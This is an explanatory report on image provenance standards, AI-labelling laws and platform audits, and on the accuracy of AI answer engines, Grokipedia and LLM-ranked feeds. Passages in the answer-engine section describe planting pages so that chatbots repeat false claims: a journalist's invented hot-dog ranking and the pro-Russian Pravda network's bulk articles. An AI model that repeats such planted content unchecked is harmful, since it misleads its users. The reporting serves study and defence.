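Investigators then have to rely on detectors that look for traces of AI generation. Young and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's own detectors are about 95% accurate for images and videos from known AI models, if nobody has tried to fool them. Off-the-shelf image detectors do considerably worse on difficult tests. The researchers also point out that a better detector can do more damage when it fails, because people will trust its answer more.

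### Privacy and the trust list

A record that helps readers trust a picture can also help identify the photographer. The World Privacy Forum's report *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* objects that manifests can contain precise locations and details about creators in a form that any compatible system can collect and combine. A photographer may include a location for an editor without expecting advertisers or police to read it later.

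According to the report, the standard's safeguards may not always work. Users can remove some kinds of information from a manifest but not others, and a company that builds C2PA into its product may not follow the advice to let users opt in. The report quotes C2PA's own study of possible harms, which acknowledges that removed information "may still be accessible" in some cases. Recovering lost manifests adds to this risk. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* warns that a hidden link may lead to an earlier manifest containing details that somebody has since deleted.

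The World Privacy Forum also objects to the power of the trust list. In *Big Tech’s standard for fighting AI fakes puts privacy on the line*, Sharon Goldman (2025) summarises its concern that small publishers and independent journalists may not qualify for the list, and that others may then dismiss their work. Signing is voluntary, but it is harder to opt out if people treat unsigned pictures as suspect. Kate Kaye, who wrote most of the report, told Goldman that "who is trusted and who isn't and who decides" remains an open question.

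C2PA answers some of these objections in general terms in its public documents. It says the core standard leaves out personal identity to protect privacy, and that people who want to attach their names can use separate extensions. Anyone may use the standard without paying a licence fee or joining the coalition. C2PA also says it doesn't intend to create a two-tier system in which people trust unsigned media less, though its explainer answers "Maybe" to the question "Should I distrust media without Content Credentials?"

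These answers are only partly convincing. Leaving out a name doesn't make a photographer anonymous if the camera signs every picture with the same key, because anyone can see that the pictures came from one camera, and if one appears under the photographer's name, it reveals who took the rest. Although the standard is free, a maker who wants a certificate that viewers' software will accept has to pass C2PA's evaluation and may have to pay a certificate authority.

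Better cryptography could help signers stay anonymous. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes methods ranging from signing under a pseudonym to full anonymity, for people in conflict zones or at protests. As with personhood credentials, a signer could prove one useful fact without revealing everything else. But a viewer who doesn't know who the signer is can't consider the signer's reputation, so the picture's credibility would depend more on the device or the credential's issuer. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, has examined seven scenarios in which provenance systems could contribute to exposure, profiling or surveillance, and it calls for safeguards in how people govern and build these systems.

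### Marking fakes or signing originals

Lawmakers have mostly concentrated on making AI companies mark synthetic content. This puts the work on a fairly small number of companies and requires nothing of ordinary photographers. Marking works well when people don't intend to deceive, but a determined forger can use a model that doesn't add marks or remove the mark afterward. Checking for a mark is therefore least reliable for deliberate fakes, the kind people most need to catch.

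Young and colleagues want AI companies to mark their output too, but call "certifying reality itself" a priority. Microsoft co-founded C2PA and so has an interest in its success, but the argument is sound. Photographers, newspapers and courts want others to believe genuine pictures, so they have a reason to sign them and keep the records. Signing also doesn't require people who make fakes to cooperate.

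Signed provenance can lead people to draw the wrong conclusion from a missing signature. Suppose there are 1,000 pictures, 900 genuine and 100 fake, and nobody manages to sign a fake. If photographers sign 5% of the genuine pictures, 855 genuine pictures and 100 fakes are unsigned. An unsigned picture is still about 90% likely to be genuine, so a missing signature is little evidence of fakery. If photographers sign 95%, only 45 genuine pictures are unsigned, and an unsigned picture is only 31% likely to be genuine. Readers would then have good reason to suspect unsigned pictures, but they would be wrong about those 45, which might well include pictures taken on cheap phones or by frightened witnesses.

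Both approaches also become harder to apply as more pictures combine camera images with AI edits. A phone may use AI to sharpen a face without its owner noticing, while another AI edit may remove a person from the scene. Labeling both pictures "AI-modified" doesn't distinguish the two edits, and leaving both unlabeled hides the removal. A manifest that shows what changed and where is more useful, but someone still has to read it and decide whether the change matters.

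## Provenance labels on platforms, in law and in readers' minds

A manifest helps readers only if it is still attached when the picture reaches them, and on news sites it hardly ever is. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, scans photographs on news sites in 122 countries each month and publishes the results in *Metawatch* (2026). In July 2026, 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) had a C2PA manifest. By November, about 40 of 7,350 did (0.54%).

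### What the scan counts

IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) explains that the scanning software picks up to 20 recent articles from each site and examines only the main picture in each. A small site in Mauritania can therefore count as much as a national newspaper with a thousand times the readers. Many publishers use outside companies to resize and deliver their pictures, which often strips out the metadata, so a newspaper may sign a picture that reaches readers without its manifest. Some sites send different files to crawlers than to people.

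The scan also leaves out video, where some broadcasters have made more progress. France Télévisions has signed its midday and evening news bulletins every day since September 2025, according to IPTC.

In other ways the figure is too high. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) lists who signed the 15 images found in July. OpenAI signed six, so their manifests presumably record that AI made the pictures. Four more were on IPTC's own website. Adobe and Canva, which make editing software, signed the other five. Some of those five may be photographs with a camera's record inside the manifest, but no camera maker or newspaper was the final signer of any of the 15.

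News sites have been losing simpler records, such as captions and photographers' names, for years. In September 2026, 89.3% of the images that IPTC sampled had no embedded metadata at all. Publishers can fix this. None of USA Today's pictures carried a credit in a 2019 study, but between 74% and 95% did in each of four scans in 2026. Across the same four scans, however, more publishers went from some metadata to none (eighteen) than from none to some (nine).

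### Two audits of AI labels

Social media platforms have promised to read the marks that AI companies put on their output and to show users a label. Indicator tested this in October 2025 by publishing 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools.

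For a second audit in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms.

| Platform | Share of AI posts labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. LinkedIn and Pinterest both scored 67%, probably because each recognised AI output from two companies out of three. IPTC (2026) explains that OpenAI and Google record AI use in a C2PA manifest, while Meta records it in an older kind of photo metadata. LinkedIn read only the manifests, so it missed everything from Meta. Pinterest read both kinds but could not interpret Google's more complex manifests, so it missed Google's output. Instagram apparently looked only for the older metadata,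 although its owner, Meta, sits on C2PA's steering committee.

These mistakes are easy to fix, since an AI company could write both kinds of record and a platform could read both. But the audit was an easy test, because Indicator used only tools from three large companies that have promised to mark their output. The published results also measure only recall, not precision, because they don't include how often platforms put AI labels on genuine photographs.

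Platforms have changed some of their labelling practices since March. YouTube began automatically labelling realistic AI video in May, according to the marketing company Passionfruit. Instagram introduced optional AI tags for creators, though those whose posts most need labelling have the least reason to use them. EMARKETER's *Instagram’s optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps* points out that the tags depend on creators' willingness to add them.

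### Why support is patchy

A platform that labels AI content pays for the engineering and may lose some engagement, while most of the benefit goes to readers and society. It also risks angering users. In 2024 Meta put a "Made with AI" label on real photographs because their owners had made small edits with AI tools. Photographers complained, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info". People who post AI images rarely complain when the label is missing, so a platform that wants to avoid trouble will prefer leaving an AI image unlabeled to labeling a real photograph by mistake.

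Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of C2PA's main promoters, told Indicator that platforms sometimes use provenance data internally without displaying it. The computer scientist Hany Farid said the audit suggests that disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms".

Signing photographs is of little use until somebody displays the signatures. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* reported in June 2025 that camera makers were waiting for news publications to adopt the system, and the publications were waiting for more cameras to support it. A company that adopts it early spends money for almost no benefit until others follow.

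When Samsung brought C2PA to its Galaxy S25 phones in early 2025, the phones signed only pictures that had been edited with AI. An ordinary photograph got no manifest, so it looked the same as an AI image that had lost its manifest or never had one. Owners therefore couldn't use the standard for its original purpose, which was to prove that a real photograph was real. Users would also learn to associate Content Credentials with AI, and might become suspicious of a news photograph that had them. Rubinlake's *Digital Provenance*, a consultancy's review of the field, lists the S25 among phones that sign pictures when they take them, so Samsung may have changed this later.

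Samsung's choice had some logic, because telling people about AI edits is useful and signing every family photograph raises the privacy problems that the World Privacy Forum described. But a phone can let its owner choose whether to sign ordinary photographs.

### Progress and overpromising

In July 2026 TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee, which guides the standard's development. C2PA (2026) presented this as a step towards global adoption and said that TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated. That total includes labels from watermarks and creators' declarations, so it doesn't show how much Content Credentials contributed. There is also no figure for how many AI-made items went unlabelled, though four months earlier TikTok had labelled only about a third of Indicator's test posts.

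*Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, a commentary from the American policy research organisation RAND, cautions against promising more security than provenance systems can deliver, according to the consultancy Rubinlake. Rubinlake also cites a mathematical analysis of C2PA's protocols, which found that the current specifications don't achieve their stated security goals. In a June 2026 test of nine major platforms, only three accepted signed files without extra work. The others had problems such as limits on file transfers and older publishing systems that strip metadata.

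C2PA and its critics can both be right. TikTok's billions of labels show that companies use the technology, while RAND's objection is about how much anyone should rely on it. Katz (2026), who works for the provenance company Encypher, argues that new laws in the European Union and California offer the best chance of telling what is real, because they will require companies to sign their media.

### The laws in December 2026

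Most of the duties in these laws first applied in 2026, and legislators have already postponed or rewritten some of them.

| Law | Who has to act | Main duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of AI systems | Put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | People and organisations that use AI professionally | Visibly label deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |
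| California AI Transparency Act | Makers of AI systems open to the public in California | Mark images, video and audio, and offer a free tool for checking them | 2 August 2026 |
| California's 2025 amendment | Large online platforms | Detect provenance data in users' posts and show it to other users | 1 January 2027 |
| China's labelling measures | AI services and platforms | Add visible and hidden labels, and check uploads for them | 1 September 2025 |
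| India's amended IT rules | AI tools and platforms | Label synthetic media and ask users to declare it | 20 February 2026 |

The duty to mark AI output was due to apply to every AI system in August, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December. Regulators have therefore had only a few days to enforce it against those older systems. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update* (2026).

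According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), the duty to label AI-generated text applies only where there has been no human review or editorial control. A newspaper can therefore publish an AI-written article without a label if an editor has reviewed it and the paper takes responsibility. That is reasonable if the editor checked the facts, but readers can't tell whether that happened.

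The Commission's voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. According to the Commission, 266 organisations had signed it by 18 November 2026, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Signatories can show that they comply by following the code. Other companies have to prove that their own methods are adequate, and national authorities may each assess them separately, so a company that works across Europe has a strong reason to sign. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) dates Meta's labelling work to February 2024, two years before Indicator found that Instagram labelled one AI image in seven.

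Article 50 applies to those who make or use AI systems, so it doesn't cover a platform that only carries other people's posts. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to public debate and lists labelling deepfakes as one way, but leaves them considerable choice. Even if every AI company marked its output, many AI images on Instagram would remain unlabelled if the platform still looked for only one kind of mark.

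California's 2025 amendment addresses that gap by requiring large platforms to look for provenance data and barring them from knowingly removing it. It also postponed the start of the whole act from January to August 2026, according to the California Legislature's summary. Duties for camera makers were to follow in 2028. Under the original act, a company can pay $5,000 for each violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

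California changed the act again on 30 September 2026. The earlier version covered only AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that the new law removes that threshold immediately, so a two-person company now has the same basic duties as Google. Even big companies seem to have been unprepared. In August, Indicator looked for detection tools from thirteen AI companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one of them.

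China's measures require AI services to put a visible label on content that could mislead people and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms then label an upload as AI-generated if the metadata shows that AI made it, "possibly" AI-generated if only the user says so, and "suspected" if the platform's software merely finds traces of AI. Readers can therefore see how good the evidence is, which a single "AI" badge wouldn't show. The measures also ban people from removing or forging labels. The internet regulator that enforces them also controls political speech, and it can use the labelling records to find out who made an item it objects to.

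India's rules require platforms with more than 5 million registered users to ask whether an upload is synthetic and to use technical means to check the answer. A platform that knowingly ignores the rules can lose its protection from liability for what users post. The government dropped a proposal to make labels cover at least a tenth of an image, but the same amendment cut the time platforms have to obey official removal orders from 36 hours to three, leaving them little time to consider whether an order is justified.

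### What an AI label does to belief

People tend to treat "made by AI" as a reason to doubt a claim, even when the claim is true. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain and randomly labelled some of the headlines "AI-generated". People rated the labelled headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI model had written them. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times the effect. Participants assumed that "AI-generated" meant AI had written the whole article without supervision, which is often wrong.

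A label on a deceptive video may also do too little to counter its influence. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments in which people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many of those who first read a warning that the video was fake still relied on it when they judged the person's guilt, including some who said they believed the warning.

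An AI label therefore has two drawbacks that a fact-check doesn't. It lowers belief in accurate posts that happen to use AI, and it leaves people to work out whether a claim is false. Fact-checkers' warnings have a clearer effect. Cameron Martel and David Rand (2024) pooled 21 experiments involving about 14,000 people and found that these warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and sharing of them by 24.7%. But fact-checkers have to examine each claim, so they can't work at the scale of software, which can read a mark on a billion images.

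### The implied truth effect

When some items carry a warning, people may give more credence to the ones that don't. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues named this the implied truth effect in 2020. In one of their experiments, about 1,500 Americans saw true and false headlines and said which they would consider sharing. People who saw no labels would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. A second group, who saw "FALSE" stamped on some of them, would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped headlines but 36.2% of the false ones without a stamp.

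Partial labelling can then do more harm than good if it covers too few false headlines. On these figures, a stamp lowered sharing of a false headline by 13.7 percentage points, while the lack of one raised it by 6.4 points. If t is the share of false headlines with a stamp, the two effects cancel when 13.7t = 6.4(1 − t), so t is about 32%. Below that share, the labels would increase total sharing of false headlines.

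This is a rough guide, since it assumes that a missing stamp has the same effect however many stamps people see. The effect would probably be weaker if stamps were rare, because fewer people would notice a missing one. Later evidence for the effect is also mixed. In a similar experiment published the same year, Katherine Clayton and colleagues found that "Disputed" and "Rated false" labels had no measurable effect on belief in unlabeled headlines.

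Those experiments tested fact-checks. Sandra Höltervennhoff and colleagues (2025) tested AI labels on images, with more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU. Labels made people less likely to believe false claims accompanied by AI images, but also less likely to believe true ones. When some images carried AI labels, people also found false claims with genuine photographs more credible. A false caption on an old photograph can therefore become more believable when readers take the missing label as a sign of honesty.

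Suppose 300 of every 1,000 images on a platform are AI-made, and the platform labels 14% of the AI-made ones, as Instagram did in the audit. Of the 958 images without a label, 258 are AI-made, or 27%. That is barely lower than the 30% among all images, so a missing label should hardly affect whether anyone believes an image is AI-made. At LinkedIn's labeling rate of 67%, the share falls to 12%. But the AI-made images still without a label would include most of the deliberate fakes, because people who want to deceive others avoid or remove the marks.

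Labels on genuine items could counteract the effect. When Pennycook and colleagues also stamped some headlines "TRUE", people were willing to share 26.9% of the false headlines that had no stamp, slightly fewer than with no labels at all. A missing stamp no longer suggested that someone had checked the headline and found nothing wrong. This result gives some support for signing real photographs as well as marking synthetic ones.

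Provenance records can also cause misplaced doubt, however. Kevin Feng and colleagues (2023), some of them from Adobe, showed 595 people in the United States and Britain a social media feed with provenance details. The details helped people doubt deceptive pictures, particularly composites. But when a record was incomplete or invalid, some people disbelieved honest pictures too. Records can fail even when nobody is being deceptive. Of the 15 manifests that IPTC found in July, one failed because the file had changed after signing, as happens when a content delivery company compresses a picture, and another because its certificate had expired.

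### The liar's dividend

People who know that convincing fakes exist may also reject real evidence. In 2019 the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the advantage this gives wrongdoers the "liar's dividend". In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-made. The claim was easy to refute because thousands of people had attended and reporters had their own pictures.

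Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno (2024) tested whether such denials work. In five experiments, more than 15,000 Americans learned about real political scandals and then read an invented response from the politician involved. When people had read about the scandal, politicians kept more support by calling the story fake than by apologising or saying nothing. The denial mostly failed when people had seen the conduct on video.

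That second result comes from a time when few people had seen a convincing AI video of an ordinary event. Viewers now have more reason to think a video might be fake, so denials may now work better against video.

Warning people about fakes can make them distrust real videos. In two experiments that John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow published in 2022, people who had read a warning about deepfakes were no better at spotting manipulated political videos, but were more likely to think that any video was fake, including the real ones. The danger is greatest for someone who films a police beating with no other witnesses to confirm it. A signature from a secure phone could help that person, but only if the platform keeps it and viewers know what it means.

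## AI answer engines and AI-ranked feeds, 2023–2026

Labels and signatures help people who look at the labelled item itself, but many people now read a summary that software has written from several sources instead. An answer engine replies to a query with such a summary, whereas a search engine gives a list of links. Microsoft added an answer engine to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Google began showing AI Overviews above its American search results in May 2024, and ChatGPT gained full web search that October. By mid-2025, Google reported more than 2 billion monthly users for AI Overviews alone.

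### From question to answer

In 2025 the BBC asked Microsoft's Copilot, "Should I be worried about the bird flu?" An answer engine typically handles such a question in five steps, and any of them can introduce an error.

1. It rewrites the question as search queries, such as "bird flu risk to humans". A query without a date may bring back old news.
2. It retrieves pages that match. Besides comparing words, it can turn the query and each passage into long lists of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. This finds pages on the right subject, whether or not they are correct.
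3. It ranks the passages and gives the top few to a language model. The passage with the crucial qualification may not be among them.
4. The model writes an answer from those passages and from what it learned in training. It may misread a passage, merge two events or fill a gap from memory.
5. It attaches citations. A link may lead to a page that doesn't support the sentence, or to no page at all.

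BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that Copilot described a vaccine trial as under way in Oxford, using a BBC article from 2006 as its source. The first three steps had let through a page almost 20 years old, and the fourth presented its contents as current. If the article did report a trial, a test that only compared the sentence with its source would have missed the error.

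If each of five steps goes right 95% of the time and the mistakes are unrelated, all five go right only 77% of the time. Improving one step may not improve another. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a small model that runs on a personal device. With 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400, more of the model's claims matched the pages it cited. But it still cited only about 40% of the sources it should have, because the search step had not found the rest.

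Readers don't see most of the pages an AI answer engine retrieves. ChatGPT cited 13.3% of the pages its searches returned, Claude 19.9% and DeepSeek 34.1%, according to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026). In the same data, about 5% of the pages ChatGPT cited were not in its search results. It may have followed links to some of them and recalled others from training.

### Testing answers about the news

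Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries, most of them members of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), tested the free versions of four AI assistants in May and June 2025. Working in 14 languages, they asked the assistants 30 questions from their audiences. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

| Assistant, spring 2025 | Any significant problem | Significant problem with sourcing |
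|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |

Gemini did badly mainly because its citations were missing or wrong. The four assistants were similar in factual accuracy, with significant errors in 18% to 22% of answers. Copilot named Francis as the current pope in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Perplexity apparently invented two quotations about a strike of refuse collectors in Birmingham and reworded a third. Developing stories caused the most problems. 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

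These scores are for models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which much stronger models have since overtaken. Assistants were already improving. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% six months later. The real improvement may have been larger, because the first round used paid versions of three of the assistants.

The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, because they compete with the assistants for audiences and want more control over how AI companies use their reporting. Their prompts asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which added another instruction the assistant could fail to follow. They didn't rate ordinary search results for the same questions.

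A newer test, run in August 2026 by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, compared six chatbots with four search engines on 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. In one example from *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed a thousand-year-old monastery in Kyiv. Russia had shelled it, and accounts aligned with the Kremlin had blamed Ukraine. Every chatbot spotted the false premise. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, but that the AI summaries above search results did worse.

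That result is encouraging for chatbots but narrow, because the questions were built on false stories and an assistant that rejected every claim would have scored perfectly. The broadcasters' test used ordinary questions, for which an assistant also has to recognise what is true.

One round of answers may not be typical either. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun publishing its own benchmark, and the title of the first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, suggests that answers change from day to day. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) notes that earlier citation studies did not check whether an engine picks the same sources when asked the same question again.

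### Whether citations support the sentences they follow

In 2023 Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check answers from four early answer engines. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Those engines are no longer current, but researchers still use the same two measures.

More recent tests cover deep research agents, which search for several minutes or longer and write a report with dozens of citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two of them. In a 2025 benchmark, the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. In a 2026 benchmark of 100 tasks drawn from actual use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The second benchmark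 used different tasks and scoring, so the lower figure doesn't mean the technology got worse.

Even at the best of these rates, readers still have to check the citations. A report with 50 citations would contain about three bad ones at 94% and 11 at 78%, and nothing in the report would show which ones. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and found that their links consistently worked and led to relevant pages, but the pages less reliably supported the claims, which is also what takes readers longest to check. Accuracy fell as the models searched more, which the researchers call an information overload effect. They recommend reading fewer sources more closely, much as Meric Casaubon did in the seventeenth century.

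### Publishing for chatbots

Site owners who used to write for search engines now write for answer engines as well. In a 2023 paper, Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues tested nine ways of rewriting a page. Adding statistics, quotations and references raised a page's visibility in the answers by up to 40%, while keyword stuffing, an old search-spam tactic, did not help. Real statistics and references improve a page, but an engine that favours them without checking them would also reward invented ones.

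In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed how little effort it can take to get AI answer engines to repeat a false claim. An article on Germain's personal website ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, put Germain first, and cited a championship that didn't exist. Within a day ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the ranking, though Claude was not. Nobody else had written about the subject, so the engines had nothing to compare the article with. A small company can exploit the same lack of sources by publishing a list of the best firms in its trade and putting itself at the top.

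Such tricks may not work for long or on every engine. Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search* reports that ChatGPT began citing fewer "best of" lists, while Google's AI Overviews cited at least as many as before for the same questions. Over the same period, Wikipedia's share of citations rose from 3.6% to 5.9%. Seer is a marketing agency that tracks such changes for its clients, who will presumably adapt to them.

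Governments may also try to influence AI answers by publishing articles on a large scale. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites with few human readers, published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024. Some researchers think the articles are intended for AI models. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33% of their answers.

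Maxim Alyukov and colleagues got a very different result when they tested four chatbots later that year. Only 5% of answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to a Pravda site. They argue that such references appear mostly where reliable sources have published little. NewsGuard's figure is closer to a worst case than to an average, because NewsGuard picked stories the network was pushing and some of its prompts imitated a propagandist seeking help with an article.

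The 2026 NPR test is further evidence that bulk publishing has not taken control of chatbots' answers, at least on stories journalists have covered. The danger is greater for local rumours, little-known companies and claims only an hour old. Chatbots used to avoid some errors by declining to answer. NewsGuard found that they gave no answer to 31% of its questions about false news stories in August 2024 and to none a year later, while the share of answers that repeated a falsehood rose from 18% to 35%.

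### Fewer visits to the sources

Answer engines depend on people who write web pages, many of whom earn money only when somebody visits. Athena Chapekis and Anna Lieb of the Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary, compared with 15% when it showed none. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits, so hardly anyone was checking the citations.

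The comparison exaggerates the effect if Google shows summaries mostly for simple questions, where people would have clicked less anyway. Google called the method flawed and the searches unrepresentative. In August 2025 it said that it was sending websites roughly as many clicks in total as a year earlier, and that slightly more of them were "quality clicks", after which the visitor did not quickly return to the results. It published no figures that outsiders could check. The total could also stay the same while some kinds of site lose many clicks and others gain them.

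Publishers report losing traffic and income. Digital Content Next, an American trade association, found that visits from Google to 19 of its members fell by a median of 10% in May and June 2025 from a year earlier. The BBC and EBU cite a fall of 25% to 30% in search traffic at the *Financial Times*. Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone*, sued Google in September 2025 and said that its income from affiliate links had fallen by more than a third from its peak. Google replied that AI Overviews send visitors to a wider range of sites. These figures may not be typical, because publishers choose which ones to release. Readers were also moving to video and social media, so AI summaries probably account for only part of the losses.

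Some publishers have negotiated payment from AI companies. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Small websites are unlikely to get such offers, and they have had little power to refuse Google because the settings that kept their text out of AI Overviews also removed their excerpts from ordinary search results. In January 2026 Britain's competition authority proposed requiring Google to let publishers opt out of AI Overviews separately.

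The evidence is stronger for question-and-answer sites, because researchers had a comparison group. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs studied Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. They compared it with similar sites in Russia and China, where people had little access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where its early version was little help. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the comparison sites. Good and bad posts declined alike, so the site was losing more than trivial questions.

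Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen found no such fall in programming communities on Reddit, perhaps because people go there for company as well as answers. A chatbot may well answer a programmer's question faster and more patiently, but its reply is private, so neither other people with the same problem nor future answer engines can find it.

### Grokipedia

In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia meant as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk considered politically biased. xAI's AI model, Grok, writes the articles and chooses the sources. Readers can suggest corrections but can't edit the articles themselves.

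For *What did Elon change?* (2025), Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded 883,858 articles, almost the entire site, within days of the launch. Of these, 56% carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. Some of the others copied Wikipedia without a notice, including an article on an Indian power station that reproduced the misprint "Commissioned on 1996".

Grokipedia's sourcing was looser than Wikipedia's. It cited at least one site blacklisted by Wikipedia's editors in 5.5% of its articles, compared with 0.6% for Wikipedia. It cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, which are tiny numbers for such a large work. Wikipedia was bound to do better when judged by its own blacklist, but ratings from outside Wikipedia showed the same pattern. Triedman also works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which the paper discloses.

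*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025; revised October 2026) matched 1,000 of Wikipedia's most frequently edited articles with their counterparts in a later version of Grokipedia and used an AI model to sort nearly 600,000 citations by type.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per 1,000 words | 34.0 | 21.8 |
| Share of citations to news | 43.5% | 30.9% |
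| Share to academic work | 27% | 10% |

The share of citations to posts, personal blogs and other user-generated content was 4.9 times as high on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. The launch study had seemed to show Grokipedia drawing more on scholarship, with 19 academic sites among its 100 most-cited and two among Wikipedia's, but that study counted websites, and Wikipedia often cites scholarly books without a link or through Google Books. Mehdizadeh and colleagues counted these citations as academic. The two studies also sampled different articles from different versions of the site.

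The type of source an article cites doesn't determine whether the article is correct. *LLMpedia* (2026) compared the accuracy of Grokipedia with that of an encyclopedia its researchers had generated from a model's memory, without searching. Grokipedia's wording was closer to Wikipedia's, but its rate of false claims was more than twice that of the generated encyclopedia. The researchers were testing their own system against a rival and used AI to extract the claims, so the result needs an independent check. Still, it suggests that finding sources is of limited use if the software then misreports them.

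Some other chatbots cite Grokipedia, so they can repeat its errors. A marketing firm estimated that Grokipedia accounted for 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's citations in early 2026, Storyboard18 reported. Another firm, Stan Ventures, estimates that mentions of Grokipedia in Google's AI Overviews fell by 87% between January and April. The Stan Ventures data may be unreliable, because they date the first mentions to early October 2025, before Grokipedia launched.

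Grokipedia has not so far drawn readers or editors away from Wikipedia. Leung and Strumpf, cited by Mehdizadeh and colleagues, studied 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies and found that those with a Grokipedia counterpart received more page views and more human edits after the counterpart appeared. Editing rose most where the two versions differed most, perhaps because people who noticed a difference went to check or correct Wikipedia.

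### Re-ranking the feed

AI also selects from what others have written. Social media companies have long ranked posts by predicting what each user will click, like or share. Language models can rank posts by their content, which lets feeds serve aims other than engagement.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, tested this on X without the company's help. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that intercepted their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four of them. After three days with no changes, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others for seven days. Two control groups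 kept their normal feeds.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that Americans' feelings had taken about three years to shift by a similar amount. The warming effect could plausibly be anything from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, though, and they measured it only a day after the experiment ended. Anger and sadness also changed by about four or five points while people were scrolling, but not measurably afterwards.

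The researchers found no significant effect on how much people used X, but this offers a platform only limited reassurance. People reshared 0.46% of posts in the group with fewer hostile posts, compared with 0.74% in its control group. That gap could be chance, but a real fall of more than a third would matter a great deal to a company that sells advertising.

About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience. That makes the result more trustworthy, since people were probably not giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. It also means that whoever controls a feed could make people slightly more or less hostile without most of them noticing.

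### AI judges that prefer AI work

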